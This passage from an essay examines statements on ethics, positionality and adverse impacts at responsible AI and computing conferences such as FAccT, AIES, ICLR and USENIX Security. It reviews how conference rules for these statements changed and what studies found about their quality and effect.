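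The adverse impact statement is the better model. It covers what might happen if people follow the paper's advice, and for most of the risks it plausibly explains how the harm would occur. Olteanu and colleagues mention dangers to authors' privacy, the chance of repeating existing values, and overload. If conferences ask for too much, researchers may stop thinking seriously about harm or even avoid responsible AI research. They also admit that some of the statements may be inappropriate in situations they have not foreseen.

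Olteanu and colleagues leave out the obvious risk that a polished statement could make harmful research look responsible. This is surprising, because elsewhere they worry that companies and researchers pay lip service to ethics. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan, who cite the viewpoint and assess their own work in response, do warn that their template could give users false confidence and that companies could use it to appear ethical. Olteanu and colleagues also propose no way to find out early whether their own advice is doing harm, although they recommend that other authors consider this. A conference could, for example, ask authors each year how long their statements took to write and whether the statements changed anything.

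The positionality statement shows that authors can write one without listing personal characteristics. Olteanu refers to earlier research on unstated values, Ekstrand to work connecting responsible AI with research on search and recommendation, and Suh to research on workers' well-being and hidden labour. Castillo mentions five years of involvement with FAccT, which readers should know because the paper criticises that conference's rules. But the authors mostly explain why they care about the subject. They write little about what they may have missed, and do not discuss how employment at Microsoft might influence two of them.

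The paper has no separate ethical considerations or limitations statement. The authors say only that they may have failed to recognise such issues. An opinion article without participants may raise few ethical concerns, but the authors could usefully have said, as a limitation, that they had not counted how many responsible AI papers lack reflections on harm.

### Help from a template or from earlier research

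Authors who want more guidance than a paragraph per statement can use the template that Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan developed with their 25 interviewees and 16 experts on impact assessment and responsible computing. Its final version has 16 questions. Researchers first describe the project and its intended uses. They then consider who might be affected, what good the work could do, and what harm could come from accidental misuse, deliberate abuse or the intended use itself. Harms from intended use include the cases that AHA! tends to miss. Finally, researchers judge how likely and how serious each harm is, and plan what to do about it.

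The order fits the advice to list harms before remedies, but the template gives remedies more weight. One expert had often seen researchers admit to a harm without proposing a remedy, and one researcher was uncomfortable finishing an assessment without knowing the next steps. Researchers who list harms first should therefore still propose remedies.

Fifteen research interns at a large American technology company tried the template for a week, each on a current project. Fourteen thought it could help them draft an impact statement. One intern, who was building technology for blind people, had assumed the project could do no harm but changed their mind while answering the questions. Some of the interviewed researchers had made the same assumption about work meant to do good, including work meant to reduce the harms of other computing research. This supports the viewpoint's claim about responsible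 AI researchers, although Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan do not say how many people thought this way.

The trial measured what the interns thought of the template. To protect unpublished projects, the team did not analyse the interns' statements, and there was no comparison group, so the trial does not show whether the template leads to better statements.

The overload that Olteanu and colleagues fear is a real possibility. The interns spent an average of 81 minutes on the template, and eight of the 15 would not commit to using it again, partly because of its length. The template covers only the impact of the finished work, so a responsible AI author would still have three other statements to write. And 16 of the 25 interviewed researchers said they began to think about a paper's impact statement only when the deadline was near.

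Jessica Hullman co-wrote the study of NeurIPS statements led by Priyanka Nanayakkara. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), she suggests that authors discuss possible harm in the related work section and cite critical research on it, instead of relying on their own impressions. Machine learning researchers have little training in social questions and little incentive to criticise themselves, but they know how to review a literature. They also know what to expect from reviewers if they leave out an important paper, whereas they often cannot tell how reviewers will use an impact statement. Since many authors write the related work section early, they might discover a problem while they can still change the project.

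In response to a draft, Nanayakkara said that impact statements rest on the idea that authors are uniquely placed to comment on their own work. Hullman accepts that authors know the details best, but finds it contradictory to say that seeing harms takes careful thought and then expect people who have never thought about harms to describe them well.

A reader commented on the post that authors would copy the same few citations from paper to paper, whatever their quality, and that truly new research may have no critical literature to cite. The reader also doubted that impact statements achieve anything, and suggested testing this by exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers. Hullman, who is also sceptical of the requirement, agreed that the proposal might create more work. She had already noted that researchers could test whether the proposal produces better statements.

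The proposal probably suits responsible AI better than it suits most of machine learning, because a critical literature on the field already exists and its researchers are more likely to know it. In the crowd-work example, the team could cite *Locating Risk* when warning that others may copy its method carelessly. A supervisor had given one designer in that study task templates that already contained the warnings, and the designer reused them unchanged. If other teams do the same, publishing the exact wording of a good warning along with the method could prevent some of the harm. The team would still have to work out what is peculiar to its method, since no earlier paper could have discussed it.

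## What happened when conferences asked for the statements

FAccT adopted most of the proposal almost immediately. Olteanu was one of the program chairs for the 2024 conference, whose submission deadline fell about two months after the viewpoint appeared. In that year's call for papers, FAccT "strongly" encouraged authors to include statements on ethical considerations, positionality and adverse impact, and linked to suggestions matching those in the viewpoint. The discussion of limitations stayed in the main text. Authors who addressed all three other topics could put those statements on an extra page beyond the 14-page limit.

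The organisers have changed the rules for every conference since then.

| Conference | Adverse impacts | Positionality | How firmly FAccT asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A statement of its own | Allowed in the anonymous submission | Strong encouragement, with an extra page for authors who address all three topics |
| 2025 | A statement of its own | Only after acceptance | Optional, with an extra page for any of the statements |
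| 2026 | Part of the entry on ethical considerations | Only after acceptance | Optional |
| 2027 | A joint statement with ethical considerations | Allowed in the submission if it cannot identify the authors, although another passage forbids it | Authors "should" submit the joint statement, although another passage makes it optional |

### From three statements to two

FAccT's 2025 guide for authors no longer strongly encouraged the statements. It listed them with acknowledgements and author contributions as "endmatter", its name for the short sections after a paper's main text. Authors no longer had a reason to write all three statements, but they also had less reason to pad them. A year earlier, a team that wanted to discuss adverse impacts had to find something to say about positionality too, or fit everything into 14 pages.

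FAccT's 2025 guide still had a separate entry for the adverse impact statement. In 2026, FAccT kept the statement's name in the list of optional sections but removed its entry and moved the content into the entry on ethical considerations. The 2027 guide, which FAccT last updated in August 2026, lists a single "ethical considerations and adverse impacts statement".

Under FAccT's new definition, authors describe the concerns and potential impacts that they "considered and mitigated while conducting the work". The organisers also encourage them to discuss what might happen after publication and how they have mitigated it. Olteanu and colleagues had advised authors to think about harms before remedies, but an author who took FAccT's wording literally would leave out any harm that nobody has yet found a way to reduce. That may be the harm readers most need to know about. Researchers already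 tend to confuse protecting participants with protecting everyone else, so a paragraph about consent and data storage could also pass for a complete answer.

The merger has advantages too. One statement is less work than two, and Olteanu and colleagues worried about overloading authors. The request has also become firmer. Under the 2025 and 2026 guides, authors "can" include the ethical considerations statement at submission, and under the 2027 guide they "should". But the statement is still listed among the sections that authors "may" include, so leaving it out breaks no clear rule.

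AIES has changed its rules less. Its 2025 *Call for Papers* made all three statements optional and offered one extra page for them, and the 2026 call repeated this wording. Both calls link to a post by Olteanu with the same title as the viewpoint. AIES therefore puts less pressure on authors than FAccT did in 2024, but it now gives them better instructions on adverse impacts than FAccT does, because it keeps the adverse impact statement separate and links to the original advice.

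### The one compulsory statement

Since 2026, FAccT has required a different kind of statement, in which every author must say whether they used generative AI to prepare the manuscript and, if so, which tool they used and for what. FAccT forbids authors to generate text with a language model, though it allows help with grammar, fluency and formatting. It can reject a paper without review if the authors fail to disclose their use of AI. The organisers introduced the disclosure rule to help reviewers judge what authors had contributed, after other conferences had trouble with machine-written submissions.

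There is a reasonable case for treating the two subjects differently. Authors know whether they used a chatbot but can only guess at the harm their work might do. A conference can also punish a false statement about chatbot use much more easily than a thoughtless one about harm. Still, the rule shows that FAccT will require a statement from everyone when it thinks the matter is important.

Even this simpler requirement was hard to enforce. In *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026), the program chairs report that some reviewers suspected undisclosed use of language models and spent time policing the rule instead of engaging with the papers. The chairs call this "a difficult and unpleasant role". They want to keep the statement but recommend a systematic procedure for handling suspected violations.

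Rules on disclosing AI use have produced many statements that leave out what readers want to know. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) surveyed 109 computer science researchers and analysed 13,867 disclosures from two conferences. Respondents consistently expected authors to take responsibility for work done with AI, but 98% of disclosures at EMNLP 2025 and 77% at ICLR 2026 contained no declaration of responsibility. Authors most often disclosed using AI to polish text or edit code, which respondents considered less important to disclose. If authors tend to report the least troubling part of the answer to a factual question, they may well do the same when a conference asks them about harm.

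### Positionality and anonymous review

To keep review anonymous, FAccT's organisers have since 2025 told authors to add positionality statements only after acceptance.

*Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, a paper from August 2026, shows both the value and the difficulty of such a statement. Its two authors write that they are queer researchers in algorithmic fairness and that the first author is a genderfluid nonbinary person. They explain that the argument draws on the first author's experience of having their gender presentation perceived differently in different contexts. In a small field, a reviewer might guess the first author's name from this description. But a reviewer who cannot see the statement does not know what experience informs the argument, or to ask which other experiences the authors may have missed.

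FAccT also keeps acknowledgements and competing interests out of submissions, so a reviewer assessing an audit of a company's product may not know whether that company employs or funds the authors. The authors add this information after the reviewers have made their recommendation, which means a vague or evasive positionality statement can be published without anyone questioning it. But anonymity also prevents reviewers from marking a paper down because of who wrote it, one of the dangers that Olteanu and colleagues saw in these statements.

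Researchers in other fields face the same conflict. De Sousa (2024) found in *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research* that anonymous review discouraged software engineering researchers from using positionality statements, as did the perception of their field as objective. Most participants applied the idea only implicitly.

The 2027 guide partly solves the problem. Under its entry on positionality, authors now have to leave a statement out of the submission only if the information might identify them. A team could say, for example, that none of its members has ever labelled hateful posts for a living, and save their career details for the final version. But under the guide's paragraph on anonymity, authors must still leave out positionality statements altogether, and the organisers may reject without review any paper that breaks the rules. Cautious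 authors will probably leave the statement out until the organisers resolve the contradiction.

### Disclosure without reflection

In *Disclosure without Engagement*, Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) analysed every positionality statement at FAccT from 2018 to 2024. The statements became much more common after the program chairs recommended them in 2024. The team found some of them thoughtful, but other statements listed aspects of the authors' identity without discussing how these might have affected the research. Authors reflected notably little on what it meant to work in industry. Some also used their identity to excuse a choice of method. For example, a team might explain an all-American sample by saying that the researchers are American, although they could have recruited people elsewhere.

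Schroeder and colleagues are particularly concerned that readers will fill the gap with stereotypes. If a statement gives only an author's ethnicity, readers have to guess how people of that ethnicity think. Such a statement may be worse than none, since the author gives up some privacy without telling readers anything reliable about the research. Olteanu and colleagues had tried to prevent this by explaining that authors could describe their perspective without listing personal characteristics. Some of the weak statements may predate that advice, but the advice clearly has not solved the problem.

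The rise in 2024 is evidence that authors respond when a conference asks. FAccT introduced the strong encouragement and the extra page together, so the rise doesn't show which one they responded to. The condition attached to the page may also have encouraged thin statements, since some authors presumably cared more about the space than about discussing their backgrounds.

For *Exploring Positionality in HCI* (2025), Singh, Dechant and colleagues reviewed 11 years of positionality statements at CHI, the conference on human-computer interaction, and surveyed 75 researchers. They report that researchers often see the statements as a box-ticking exercise, and that authors seldom discuss how their positions influenced the work. The statements appear mostly in papers on sensitive subjects, and they may affect researchers from marginalised groups. Singh and colleagues conclude that the statements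 can be valuable but should not serve as a mark of rigour, and that authors should decide what to put in them.

Both reviews cover only positionality. None of the studies described in this section examines the adverse impact statements at FAccT or AIES, and such a study may not exist yet. It is therefore unclear how many authors at these conferences write adverse impact statements, or whether the statements mention serious harms. The closest substitutes are the studies of NeurIPS, where most authors work on subjects other than responsible AI.

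### Whether reviewers' objections change the research

A statement might also help by giving reviewers something to question. At FAccT in 2025, reviewers and area chairs flagged 45 of 812 submissions for possible ethical concerns. The program chairs of FAccT (2025) write in *Reflections on the FAccT 2025 Review Process* that the most common reason was that a study of human subjects didn't mention review by an ethics committee. This omission is easy to spot, and it concerns how researchers treat participants. The chairs don't say how many flags, if any, concerned harm after publication. They recommend that reviewers raise ethical concerns in their reviews so that authors can respond.

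Authors do respond to reviewers' ethics concerns, but their concessions may not last. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied ICLR, which publishes the reviews of rejected papers as well as accepted ones. They found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethics between 2022 and 2026, 1,857 of which were rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later versions of these papers, read the likely matches by hand and confirmed 446. They then compared each new version with the original concern.

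In 217 cases (49%), the authors had made no visible change in response to the concern. In another 153 (34%), they had mainly changed the wording, for instance by adding a limitation or a discussion of harm. Only 76 (17%) had changed the methods or procedures in question, such as by removing identifying details from data or adding a safety evaluation.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left them out of the next version. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern. The team invited 25 researchers to an interview, and three agreed. One described peer review as "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared it to a coin flip.

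These figures could overstate or understate the effect of ethics review. The team could not count projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and it left out accepted papers, whose authors may have made changes to get them accepted. But some of the 76 changes might have happened without a flag. Without a comparison group of unflagged papers, the team cannot tell how much difference the flags made.

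The 153 papers with new wording also matter more for impact statements than their classification suggests. Nishi and colleagues wanted to know whether reviewers steer research, so they did not count a new discussion of harm as a change to the research. Olteanu and colleagues ask for such a discussion, so by their standard some of these revisions would be successes if the authors described the harm well. Nishi and colleagues' study does weaken the hope that writing about harm near the end of a project will lead authors to do the project differently.

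Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially tell the next conference about earlier flags, and that conferences review ethics before researchers collect their data. Early advice may need to be compulsory to have much effect. Two senior security researchers recalled that a service that answered authors' ethical questions about their papers closed partly because few people used it.

### Requiring, encouraging or allowing

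That recollection comes from interviews in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026), a study of the four leading conferences on computer security. One of them, USENIX Security, required an ethics section in every paper in 2025. The section covers harm from the research process as well as from publication, so it resembles FAccT's joint statement.

The best argument for a requirement came from one interviewee, who said that the papers with the worst ethical problems are often those whose authors "don't realize that ethics is applicable". These authors won't write a statement if it is optional. In 2024, before the requirement, only 28% of USENIX Security papers contained any of the ethics-related terms that Hantke and colleagues searched for. More than half of their 20 interviewees said that ethics sections helped them reflect, and one had thought more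 about ethics for USENIX Security than for any other conference.

The rule also caused problems. Many authors did not expect it, and the first submission round had a rejection rate of over 20%, primarily because papers lacked the section. One chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates it". Two junior researchers admitted to copying text from other papers or using a language model to write the section. Some researchers in fields such as cryptography did not know what to write. The interviews cannot show how common these reactions were, and people who care about ethics were probably more willing to take part.

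When a conference encourages statements instead of requiring them, it doesn't reject papers for lacking one, and authors remain free to protect their privacy. FAccT's experience in 2024 suggests that encouragement can also work quickly, at least when authors get extra space. But the authors who respond are likely to be those who already think about harm, and a conference that later weakens its encouragement may lose many of the statements, as NeurIPS did when it ended its requirement.

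Allowing statements without requiring them, as AIES does, takes a conference almost no effort. It should also produce less boilerplate, because authors with nothing to say can skip the statement. But this policy is hard to reconcile with the viewpoint's main argument. If responsible AI researchers overlook harm because they assume their work is beneficial, those who most need to write an adverse impact statement will be the least likely to volunteer one.

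The best rule probably differs from one type of statement to another. The case for a requirement is strongest for adverse impacts, because authors reveal nothing about themselves and can answer in a few sentences, even if only to explain why they foresee no harm. The case is much weaker for positionality, because a compulsory statement could push people into disclosing things that expose them to prejudice. But according to ACM RESPECT's *AI Statement*, the computing conference's organisers require positionality statements because they hold that all knowledge is socially situated. Authors at RESPECT may be more used to writing about themselves than most computer scientists are. At FAccT and CHI, many authors already disclose without reflecting, and a requirement would probably produce more unreflective statements.

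A conference should keep its rule for a while, whichever one it chooses. Half of the security researchers complained that the guidelines changed from year to year, and authors at FAccT could make the same complaint.

FAccT also has a gentler way to enforce a requirement than rejecting papers at the outset. In 2026, it introduced a revision round, giving authors about three and a half weeks to revise 304 papers before reviewers and area chairs assessed the new versions. It accepted 216 of them, two thirds of all the papers it accepted that year. Area chairs could use this round to request an adverse impact statement where one is missing or empty, while they can still influence the outcome. Statements could be added to the other accepted papers before publication. The research would already be finished, so authors would mostly be changing what they tell their readers.
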